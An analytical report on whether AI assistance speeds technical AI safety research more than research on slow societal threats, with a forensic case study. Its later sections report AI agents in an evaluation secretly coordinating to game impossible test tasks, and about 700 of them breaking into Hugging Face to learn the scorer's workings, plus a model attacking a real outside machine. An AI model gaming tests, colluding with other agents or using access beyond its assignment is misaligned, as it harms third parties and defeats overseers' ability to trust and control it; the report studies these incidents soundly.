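# How much AI assistants speed up technical AI safety research, and how much they speed up research on slow societal threats

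## The two kinds of research and the claim about them

AI safety research studies how AI systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is technical. Researchers test what a model can do, look inside it to find out why it behaves as it does, and change its training when it behaves badly. Other researchers study what happens to jobs, elections, courts and public opinion as AI takes over work that people used to do.

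Both groups now use AI systems as assistants. One worry is that AI makes the technical work much faster but does little for the societal work, and so leaves the slower harms less and less understood. No published study appears to have timed both kinds of research on the same scale, so testing this worry requires comparing evidence from separate sources, some of it weak.

The assistants in question are mostly AI agents, which *The End of Search, The Beginning of Research* defines as AIs that are given a goal and can pursue it autonomously. An agent might, for instance, write a program, run it, read the result and try again. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an internal study by the company behind ChatGPT, estimated that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours,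 up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI was assessing its own products, and it cautions, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), that part of the rise may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks that it has also timed people doing. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reportedly found that the newest models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, though this figure comes at third hand from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). Naam replies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*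 that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents managing far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks.

### Threats that build up slowly

A slow societal threat is a harm from AI that builds up over years through many small changes in institutions, work, culture or politics, with no single triggering event. Writers also use the terms "structural risk" and "accumulative risk", though not always with quite the same meaning.

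In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue against sorting every AI risk into misuse, where a person does wrong, or accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both labels identify only the last link in a causal chain. With an avalanche, they write, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their main example is the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise immediately and completely, or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped cause the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered. Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose asking whether a risk would fall if one person behaved differently. If it would stay about the same, the cause lies in the incentives around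 that person.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) applied this kind of thinking to human extinction and to declines from which humanity cannot recover. Most writing on such outcomes pictured a decisive event, typically a takeover by a superintelligent machine. Alongside this, she proposed an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and lost rights have weakened institutions for years when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Because it includes a trigger, her version strictly speaking falls outside the definition above. The difference matters less to researchers than it may seem, because on her account even a modest shock can bring down a society that is fragile enough, so research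 should focus on how it became fragile.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over economies, states and cultures without any triggering event or any AI seeking power. According to the paper, these systems serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. That dependence gives governments and firms a reason to keep people fed, schooled and reasonably content. AI that replaces human labour removes that reason and leaves people with less money and leverage to steer with. The paper also describes a milder outcome in which people stay wealthy, and perhaps grow wealthier, but no longer make the decisions. Output would keep growing, so the usual economic statistics would look healthy.

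All three works argue from history, analogy and scenario, so they leave open how far any of this has begun. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that labour's share of American GDP has stayed around 60% for over a century; it would be falling if displacement were already under way. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh's scenario and theirs for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Even a reader who doubts the catastrophic endings may still want to know whether people are losing influence over the institutions they live under.

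### A slow chain and an acute crisis

*Gradual Disempowerment* gives a concrete example of a slow threat in its argument about taxes. Firms adopt AI because their competitors do. Workers lose wages, and young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish. The state collects less from citizens' earnings and more from the profits of AI companies. Like a state that lives on oil revenue, it then has less need of its citizens' productivity or consent, and so less reason to educate them or give them a say. Citizens who have lost their income sensibly ask the government to redistribute some of the new wealth, which gives the government new economic leverage over them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a shorter path, in which capable AI leads to job losses and people can no longer afford basic needs. It places much of the remedy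 in how society adapts to AI and whether people's needs are met, rather than in the technology itself.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running the agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intrusion was first detected by the language models the company uses to sort security alerts. The company then used analysis agents to examine the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours, it had built a timeline, identified the credentials the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys, work that it estimates usually takes days. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a computing service it used for training, and it paused part of the training of its latest models for two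 weeks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

The break-in had a known date and a log, and the system's owner could switch something off. Nobody keeps a log of the tax chain, where each step is a lawful decision that looks reasonable to whoever makes it. Some of the people who would have to act on a warning also gain from the change.

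### From question to accepted result

Crisis-response research is technical work prompted by an acute AI failure or the fear of one. It covers incident forensics (reconstructing what happened), evaluations (testing what a model can or will do), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and fixes to models.

OpenAI divides its research into six phases, listed by Help Net Security: choosing a direction, designing an approach, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating findings. The framework comes from Epoch AI, a research institute. It suits a laboratory that owns what it studies, but a list for research on slow threats should also include getting access to the people concerned and getting the result accepted outside the research group.

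| Step | Crisis-response research | Research on a slow societal threat |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An incident or a feared behaviour often supplies it | Researchers must first decide which changes count as a loss of human influence |
| Measure | A test that the model passes or fails, or a log to explain | An indicator that someone has to invent and defend |
| Access | Logs, model internals and computing power, usually in one company's hands | Consent from firms, agencies, workers or households |
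| Evidence | Run the model again, or read the record | Interviews, surveys, observation and official records, often over years |
| Analysis | Rebuild the sequence of events or compare scores | Separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed |
| Check | Repeat the attack or the test after the fix | Look for the same pattern in other places and periods |
| Acceptance | Engineers and the model's owner act on it | Legislators, regulators and the public have to find it credible and fair |

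One of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, illustrates the right-hand column. A researcher has to define a major decision and say when a manager who approves an AI's recommendation still counts as having made the decision. Companies then have to give the researcher access, and their managers have to answer candidly about something they may not have noticed. The study also has to be repeated to show a trend. Even a clear trend leaves open how to tell AI that extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues list as a basic unsolved question. They concede that many of these systems have no external reference point to measure against.

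Acceptance is harder too. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list what a collective rule on AI would require: a sufficiently common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them, and political means of punishing those who cross them. Of these, engineers can deliver only the means of monitoring.

The columns describe typical cases, and real projects cross between them. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks in which structural causes are "especially important" has vague boundaries. A fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car looked at first like a failure of machine vision. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive,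 and an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its rivals. An inquiry that examined only the software would have missed this cause. The Hugging Face investigation needed cooperation between companies as well as fast log analysis. In *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident*, OpenAI committed to continue investigating with Hugging Face, which its agents had attacked.

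Some work on slow threats is also technical. Kulveit and colleagues ask for evaluations of how well AI systems can sway people emotionally, write persuasive prose or create new ideologies. Kasirzadeh wants computer simulations of how disruptions spread from one part of society to another. AI agents can presumably help with these about as much as with any other programming. A fair comparison therefore has to look at each step of the research rather than at the field as a whole.

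### The claim in three parts

The worry about lopsided help contains three propositions, and each needs its own evidence.

- **(a)** AI assistance speeds up technical safety research more than it speeds up research on slow societal threats. Speed-up means the time a piece of research takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, at equal quality.
- **(b)** The cause is that research on slow threats needs field data (evidence from people and organisations in their ordinary setting), institutional knowledge (the unwritten knowledge that insiders have of how an organisation works), stakeholder trust (the willingness of the people under study to grant access and answer candidly) and political legitimacy (acceptance, by the public and by those who must act, that a finding or remedy came from a fair and authorised process).
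- **(c)** Research on slow threats therefore falls further behind as AI assistance grows.

Proposition (a) could be true and (b) false. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026 at list prices, by the company's count, and hardly any sociology department can spend that much. If money explains the gap, a grant would close much of it. Another possible explanation is that too few people are working on the problem. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained in 2019 that social scientists, except for some economists, had been slow to pay attention to AI. A third is the way developers train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot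 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. If training explains the gap, AI should also help less with technical research whose success is hard to check, and there is some evidence that it does. In the experiment behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents spent up to six days on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the original authors rejected both of the resulting manuscripts. The work required no interviews or government cooperation, but the agents lacked judgement about which directions to pursue and when to turn back.

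Proposition (b) could also be true without (c). A study that takes three years because people take three years to change need not slow the field if enough teams run such studies in parallel. The word "behind" is also ambiguous. Research on slow threats might be far behind technical research and still keep pace with the threats, if those take decades to develop. Or it might fall behind the threats themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI deployment to move faster than the institutions that regulate it, and in that case a modest speed-up would not be enough. The argument for deferring work on slow threats until AI can do more of it depends heavily on which of these is right.

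(c) could also come true without (a). Between January and September 2026, the documented working weeks that OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77%, through new hires and existing staff changing projects. The growth picked up markedly after the response to the Hugging Face break-in. If crises regularly draw in researchers this way, research on slow threats could fall behind even if AI assistants helped both kinds of work equally.

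## How to measure and predict a research speed-up

Most measurements of AI assistance cover a single kind of task, such as writing code or summarising papers. Comparing technical safety research with research on slow threats requires measuring whole projects, from the first question to an accepted result. A project's overall speed-up can be calculated from the speed-up on each task and the share of the project's time that the task takes. Even a very fast assistant can do little for a project if most of the time goes to work it doesn't speed up.

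### From faster steps to a faster project

Suppose a project takes time T without AI. AI can make some of its steps faster, and those steps take up a fraction p of the original time. This fraction is the automatable share. If AI does these steps s times faster and leaves everything else alone, they shrink from pT to pT/s, while the other steps still take (1 − p)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the speed-up of the whole project:

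S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl's 1967 work on how much faster a program runs on many processors at once.

If an AI does its share of a project 20 times faster, the speed-up of the whole project depends on how large that share is. Suppose a project would take 100 weeks without AI. If the AI's share is 90 weeks, those shrink to 4.5 and the project takes 14.5 weeks, a speed-up of 6.9 times. If its share is 40 weeks, those shrink to 2 but the other 60 don't change, so the project takes 62 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. These shares are illustrative and weren't measured in any field.

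| Speed-up of the automatable steps (s) | Whole project, p = 0.9 | Whole project, p = 0.4 | Ratio between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 4.3 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 1.7 | 6 |

S cannot exceed 1/(1 − p), however fast the AI gets. The project with the smaller share gets most of its possible gain from an AI that is only five times faster. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives a more extreme example. If engineers spend 20% of their time generating candidate designs, a generator that is 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of 1.235, and an infinitely fast one by 1.25. The paper uses this example to warn against careless extrapolation, not to argue against large gains from AI, because agents may also speed up specification, debugging and verification, which would raise p.

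Better AI can therefore help in two ways, which have different consequences for the claim that research on slow threats will fall further behind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, distinguishes efficiency, which is how much an AI gets done on tasks it can do, from capability, which is the share of tasks it can do at all. In that model, each 1% advance in technology shrinks the human-only share by a fixed percentage. Suppose the same rule held for both projects in the table, and their human-only shares halved, from 0.1 to 0.05 and from 0.6 to 0.3. The ceilings would rise from 10 to 20 and from 1.7 to 3.3, and the ratio between them would stay at six. So once the automated steps take almost no time, the ratio keeps growing only if the human-only share shrinks proportionally faster in technical work.

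Whether it does depends on what that share consists of. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, derives the same ceiling for people working with AI agents, and attributes it to decisions that an agent cannot infer from what it already knows. Liang's model covers only thinking. Interviews, clinical trials and regulatory approval add a separate delay that better judgement by the agent would not remove. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* likewise expects little speed-up in work on hardware, in changing an organisation's norms, or in winning a company's internal support for a safety measure. It notes that organisational culture typically takes months or years to change. The essay is about technical safety and security work, which all three tasks slow down, so p is below 1 there too.

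It is also easy to overestimate s. The previous section cited "time horizons", the length of task that AI agents can complete, but these don't directly give a speed-up. METR (2026) explains in a January note that a model that succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length cannot take over all shorter tasks, since some are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Measuring the speed-up would require recording how long a person spends writing instructions, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work by hand. Checking can take a lot of time. Liang calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task without error in only 36.6% of attempts, so a person has to check its work along the way.

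In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of step-by-step accounting to biomedicine. They divided research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication, with ethics approval and permits as a separate task. From published studies they estimated that AI of the time could roughly double the speed of research, and that future systems might do the thinking up to 100 times faster and the laboratory work up to 25 times faster. One of their examples is a protein-engineering system that took six months, including shipping delays, to finish a project that would normally take six to twelve. Its developers thought it could finish in one or two weeks if it ran continuously, without waiting for shipments, which would raise the speed-up from 1–2 times to 15–50 times. Hebenstreit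 and colleagues also consulted eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and running of experiments but found it plausible that it would do so for writing and reviewing papers.

The formula treats a project as a fixed list of steps, where doing more of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, shows that this is probably wrong for AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and extra code were useless without a matching amount of other work, nobody would have had reason to produce more than twice as much. Kwa infers that researchers can partly substitute code for other work. Assuming they also divide their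 time sensibly, he estimates that output per researcher rose by a factor of about 2.5. He allows that the factor could be below 2 if AI writes wordier code or if researchers generate a lot of code that is barely useful, and some of his colleagues disagree with the whole exercise. Anthropic's research and development as a whole would speed up by less, since it also depends on computing power.

This kind of substitution probably helps technical research more. A laboratory that can write code quickly can run ten experiments instead of debating which one to run. A researcher studying how managers reach decisions can't as easily replace interviews with code, so the strict formula is probably more accurate for that kind of research.

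### Duration and throughput

A speed-up shortens each study, but a field can also learn more per year by running more studies at once. Its throughput, the number of studies finished per year, equals the number under way divided by the years each one takes.

Consider a team that supervises five year-long studies. If AI takes over the transcription, scheduling and first drafts, the same people might be able to supervise 20. They would finish four times as many studies a year, although each would still take a year and its speed-up would be exactly 1. When the automatable share p is small, running more studies at once raises output more than shortening each one. With p at 0.4, shortening the studies with an infinitely fast AI would raise the output of a team with five under way from 5 a year to only 8.3. Liang cites a counterpart to Amdahl's law, Gustafson's law, under which people can use extra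 capacity to take on more work in the same time instead of finishing a fixed job sooner.

Running more studies at once is a good substitute for running them faster when the studies don't need each other's results. Twenty teams can ask the same question in twenty cities and compare answers. But if three year-long studies each build on the findings of the last, they take three years, however many other projects run at the same time. More studies also don't help if they all finish too late, as when a legislature votes in June and the results arrive in December. Technical experiments often build on each other too, but when each takes an afternoon, three in a row fit into a week.

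### What people feel and what trials measure

Estimating s for real work is hard because people change what they do once AI makes part of it faster. A May note by METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day on four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), at an hour each. AI then halves the time that a pull request takes. The old day's work now takes six hours, a speed-up of 1.33, which is what the formula gives for p = 0.5 and s = 2. But if the engineer still spends four hours on pull requests, they now complete eight. The new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, which makes the speed-up look like 1.5. The gain in the value of the work lies between the two figures.

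The gap grows as the tool gets more powerful. In METR's second example, pull requests that used to take five hours now take one, and the speed-up is 1.67 for the old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3 for the new tasks. METR calls a job that people take on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Someone who reports that AI has made them three times faster may well be thinking of a few such tasks.

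A randomised trial avoids this problem by fixing the tasks before assigning AI use. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. This means they believed AI had given them a speed-up of 1.25, when the actual figure was 0.84. Outside experts had also predicted time savings, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

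That trial used the AI tools of early 2025, and it matters now mainly because it showed a gap between the effect developers believed AI had and the measured effect. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers from the original study, AI cut task time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. Among the new recruits, AI cut task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. These are speed-ups of about 1.2 and 1.04 times, and both intervals include no effect.

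METR (2026) still thinks the developers are probably faster with AI than these figures suggest, and calls its own data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so those keenest on AI stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Those who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long tasks had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to correct for the missing people and tasks. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the overall speed-up rose from about 6% to about 20%, but its author does not present the higher figure as a best guess.

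Surveys give much larger estimates than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, although METR concedes that they may be overcorrecting. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. The survey and the trials covered different people, tools and mixtures of tasks, so the gap between the survey's figure of 3 and the trials' 1.2 is not all error. But in the 2025 trial, the only study METR knows of that compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure, participants thought AI had sped them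 up when it had slowed them down.

These problems make it hard to compare the two kinds of safety research directly. Asking interpretability researchers and sociologists how much time AI saves them would give a fair comparison only if both groups misjudged it by a similar amount. Trials like METR's miss the people and tasks that AI helps most, so they would probably understate the speed-up most in the field where it is largest, making the two fields look more alike than they are.

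### Predicting from how researchers check results

Because few measurements exist, several writers have tried to predict which research AI will speed up, usually starting from how easily people can tell good results from bad. A reliable check helps even when developers do not train an AI on it, because people can use it to see whether the AI did well and keep adjusting their methods until it does.

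Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research into three grades by how its results can be checked, not by the kind of thinking involved. In the easiest, which he calls "number-go-up", researchers try to improve a single figure, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was well run, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts next. These questions are fuzzier, but researchers can test their answers with experiments and mathematics, and experts have a good record of reaching agreement. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, people rely almost entirely on thinking and arguing. Relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it doesn't belong in this last grade because physicists could test it.

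Carlsmith classifies much of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, as normal science. He considers it unusually well placed even within that category, because researchers can manipulate a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed. Economists, by contrast, often cannot run controlled experiments and must fit curves to existing data.

By these criteria, research on slow threats falls into more than one grade. Estimating how AI has affected wages is normal science, though economists can rarely run controlled experiments. Deciding which changes in a government office amount to a loss of human influence is largely conceptual. Forecasting where such changes will lead by 2040 is futurism, and the answer will come too late to help anyone judge the forecast.

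Research that is hard to check need not be slow, however. Carlsmith is unsure that AI will master conceptual work last. Models already seem to him better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and an argument does not have to wait for an experiment. Research that is easy to check can also be slow. Turnout in the local elections five years from now will be easy to check, but nobody can measure it until then. Checkability affects how well AI can do a step, but a step that consists mostly of waiting stays slow however well AI does it.

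*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* adds another predictor, which is whether people have already worked out a procedure. It separates "pipeline automation", in which AI carries out steps that people designed, from "research automation", in which AI also comes up with the ideas. The essay argues that many safety pipelines are ready for automation now, including writing evaluations and labelling features inside a model, but is much more sceptical about research automation with current systems. It predicts that AI will take on substantial technical work on evaluations and monitoring before it can help much with threat modelling, which means working out how a system might cause harm. Much research on slow threats is still at the threat-modelling stage, since its indicators are new and disputed.

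### Scoring whole fields

A forecast from January 2026 used considerations like these to predict the order in which ten areas of AI research would reach a tenfold speed-up. Five were safety areas, and five were capabilities areas, which aim to make models more powerful or cheaper to run. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and took a weighted average. The weights were 2.5 for the quality of feedback, 2.5 for how far the work is limited by labour instead of computing power, 1.5 for reliance on engineering over insight, 1 for short tasks, 0.5 for economic incentive, 0.4 for the risk of sabotage by a scheming AI, and 0.2 for the availability of training data. The ratings combine his own judgement, after skimming papers in each area, with ratings from three AI models.

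Capabilities research averaged 6.45, higher than the 5.21 for safety. Within safety, evaluations for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, interpretability 5.53 and alignment theory 4.04. The author says he spent about a week on this and asks readers to take it lightly. His conclusions are sensitive to the weights, and an advance in AI might speed up all ten areas at nearly the same time. He also left out human bottlenecks, the effects of partial automation, how much of the work can run in parallel, and the movement of researchers between fields.

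The factor for computing power makes sense for his purpose, because extra AI labour does little for a project that is waiting for chips. But alignment theory gets a perfect 10 on this factor because it needs hardly any computing, and that one rating supplies nearly three quarters of the area's score. The right-hand column below shows the scores recalculated from the published ratings without this factor, with the other six weights scaled up to compensate.

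| Area | Published score | Without the computing factor |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5.93 | 5.2 |
| AI control (keeping a possibly hostile model from doing damage) | 5.78 | 4.8 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | 4.6 |
| Scalable oversight (using AI to help people check AI) | 4.76 | 3.9 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | 1.6 |
| Average of the five safety areas | 5.21 | 4.0 |
| Average of the five capabilities areas | 6.45 | 7.3 |

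The order of the safety areas stays the same, but alignment theory drops far below the rest, and capabilities research extends its lead from 1.2 points to more than 3. The distances between areas therefore depend heavily on this single choice.

None of the ten areas is societal, and a model built this way would probably overrate one that was. For example, a study that follows the same firms for three years needs almost no computing power, so it would score close to 10 on that factor, which is worth up to 2.6 points more than a score of 1. Its length would lower its score by at most one point under "short tasks". The computing factor makes sense only if research that isn't limited by computing power is limited by labour, which AI can supply. A study that is waiting for next year's interviews is limited by neither. An average also lets high scores offset low ones, whereas in Amdahl's formula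 the slow share limits the overall speed-up, however much faster the rest becomes.

A rougher ranking from mid-2026, *Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, includes fields closer to societal work. It scores ten fields out of 5 on the quality of their feedback and on AI companies' incentive to automate them. Scalable oversight came first, followed by interpretability. Technical governance, which here includes forecasting, threat models and ways of verifying how people use AI hardware, came seventh, with 3 for feedback and 2 for incentive. Its feedback score would have been lower, because so much depends on whether regulators and companies adopt the results, but tracking hardware has clear tests of success. Its incentive score is low because companies have little reason to automate work that would help others regulate them. Field building, which means founding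 organisations and communities, came eighth with 1 for feedback and 2 for incentive, partly because investments can take months or years to show results.

These two fields share some of the difficulties of research on slow threats, though neither is part of it. They depend on outside institutions, and it takes a long time to learn what worked. Their low rank fits the claim that AI assistance favours technical work, but the support is weak. The ranking is one person's educated guess, and two theoretical fields that need no outside cooperation, theoretical alignment and agent foundations, rank even lower. The two rankings also disagree about well-known technical fields. The January forecast put evaluations first among the safety areas, while the later ranking puts them sixth, with only 2 out of 5 for feedback, because its author thinks models are poor at inventing new tests.

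A commenter on the later ranking doubted that the fields would speed up in much of an order. The commenter thought that models already have enough specialist knowledge but lack a general ability to do exploratory research, and that once they gain it, all the fields will speed up at about the same time. If that is right, fields with easily checked results will not keep their advantage for long, and the remaining differences will come mostly from steps that require waiting for other people or for time to pass.

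## Incident forensics

Investigating an AI incident means obtaining the records, reconstructing what happened, inferring why the system acted as it did, checking the account and publishing it. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good case for studying which of these steps AI shortens, because the victim, the company that ran the agents and a team of outside researchers all published accounts.

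OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, mostly about how to get a passing score despite the impossible tasks. On 11 July, roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, looking for information about the test.

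### Hugging Face reads the log

Hugging Face estimates that AI cut its log analysis from days to hours, which is the closest any of these accounts comes to a speed-up figure. The estimate is plausible, though no timed comparison supports it. At ten seconds per event, a person would need about 47 hours, or six working days, to read all 17,000 events. An experienced analyst would search and filter the log instead of reading every line, so the true saving may be smaller.

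Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which meant submitting real attack commands and malicious code. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. This also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials in-house. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, the Trump administration was then weighing a ban on open-source models, which might have closed off this option. A smaller firm without the hardware to run a large model could have lost much of the time saving.

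The log analysis did not reveal who was behind the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it did not know which model had driven the agents and was still assessing whether the attackers had reached customer data. It had called in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. According to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to ask it to revoke some credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that at least a week had passed by then since the agents first misbehaved. AI agents could rebuild the sequence of events in hours, but the two companies had to combine their evidence to identify the culprit.

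Hugging Face also corrected its blog post on 29 July to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal, a cloud-computing company (Fortune, 2026). The agents had used an unsecured service that one of Modal's customers was running on the company's platform.

### Six days at OpenAI

The outside researchers had far more to read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, but about 63,000 were ordinary messages.

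Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. If they averaged only one million, the whole set would come to nearly a billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than thirty working years to read it. Wijk and colleagues gave the job to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which often managed large teams of other agents.

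Much of the work consisted of twelve "sweeps", each a search for one kind of behaviour, such as taking part in the attack or thinking about alerting a human. In each sweep, the model went through every transcript in sections, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote up its conclusions. One sweep produced the estimate that 700 agents joined the attack.

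The agents also helped reconstruct the timeline. The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each agent's run but not for the actions in between, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those in the time available. The investigators had an analysis agent search for moments when an agent happened to see the real time, such as by asking the computer for the date. The analysis agent then wrote a program to collect these times, and the team used them to estimate when the actions in between took place. To test the method, the team hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The test mainly covered stretches with many known times, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

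This suits AI agents well because a program can compute the error, so investigators don't have to rely on anyone's claims. Much of the rest of the investigation had no such test.

The analysis used roughly $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided free. Spread over three people and six days, that is about $22,000 per person per day, nine times what the median OpenAI researcher was using in October. OpenAI also raised the limits on how fast the team could use the model. A university group with the same transcripts and an ordinary budget could not have worked at this pace, so part of the time saving depended on this support from OpenAI.

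### Inferring motive

A timeline does not explain why an agent acted. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", argues that a harmful action alone does not show that a model knowingly went against its developer's intentions. Researchers who have looked closely at alarming behaviour have mostly found benign explanations.

Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their test worked. Early accounts had said they were trying to steal the test's answers, an explanation the newsletter Platformer acknowledged it had been repeating in error. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They believed that the scorer would reject a correct answer obtained in the wrong way, and hoped that records of other test runs would show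 how it graded answers. The new explanation is still not benign, since the reasoning also showed that the agents recognised the attack as outside their assignment.

About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had withdrawn even from its own researchers, so the team could not test this explanation by putting the model back in a similar situation and changing one detail. Technical researchers are supposed to have an advantage over people who study society because they can run such experiments, but this team had to work from documents and interviews, much as a historian would.

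Anthropic had more freedom with its own model. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation's machine during a security exercise, because a configuration error had connected the exercise to the internet. Anthropic found that only 1% of the model's blocks of reasoning considered that the machine might belong to an outsider, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. When Anthropic questioned the model months later, 79% of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and 21% described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. Such late answers are weak evidence of what drove the original behaviour, but these fit the transcript. The model had also tried eight times to abandon the task before it attacked anything. Anthropic concluded that this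 incident was less worrying than three others it had found.

### What the analysis agents got wrong

The agents at OpenAI produced well over a thousand pages of analysis in six days. Wijk and colleagues found these reports hard to understand, and the most important findings were often not prominent. For two of the twelve sweeps, on joint projects and on how the agents organised themselves, the team had no time to read and use much of the results. They spot-checked as much as they could, but a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without a lot of surrounding context, so they had to defer substantially to the agents.

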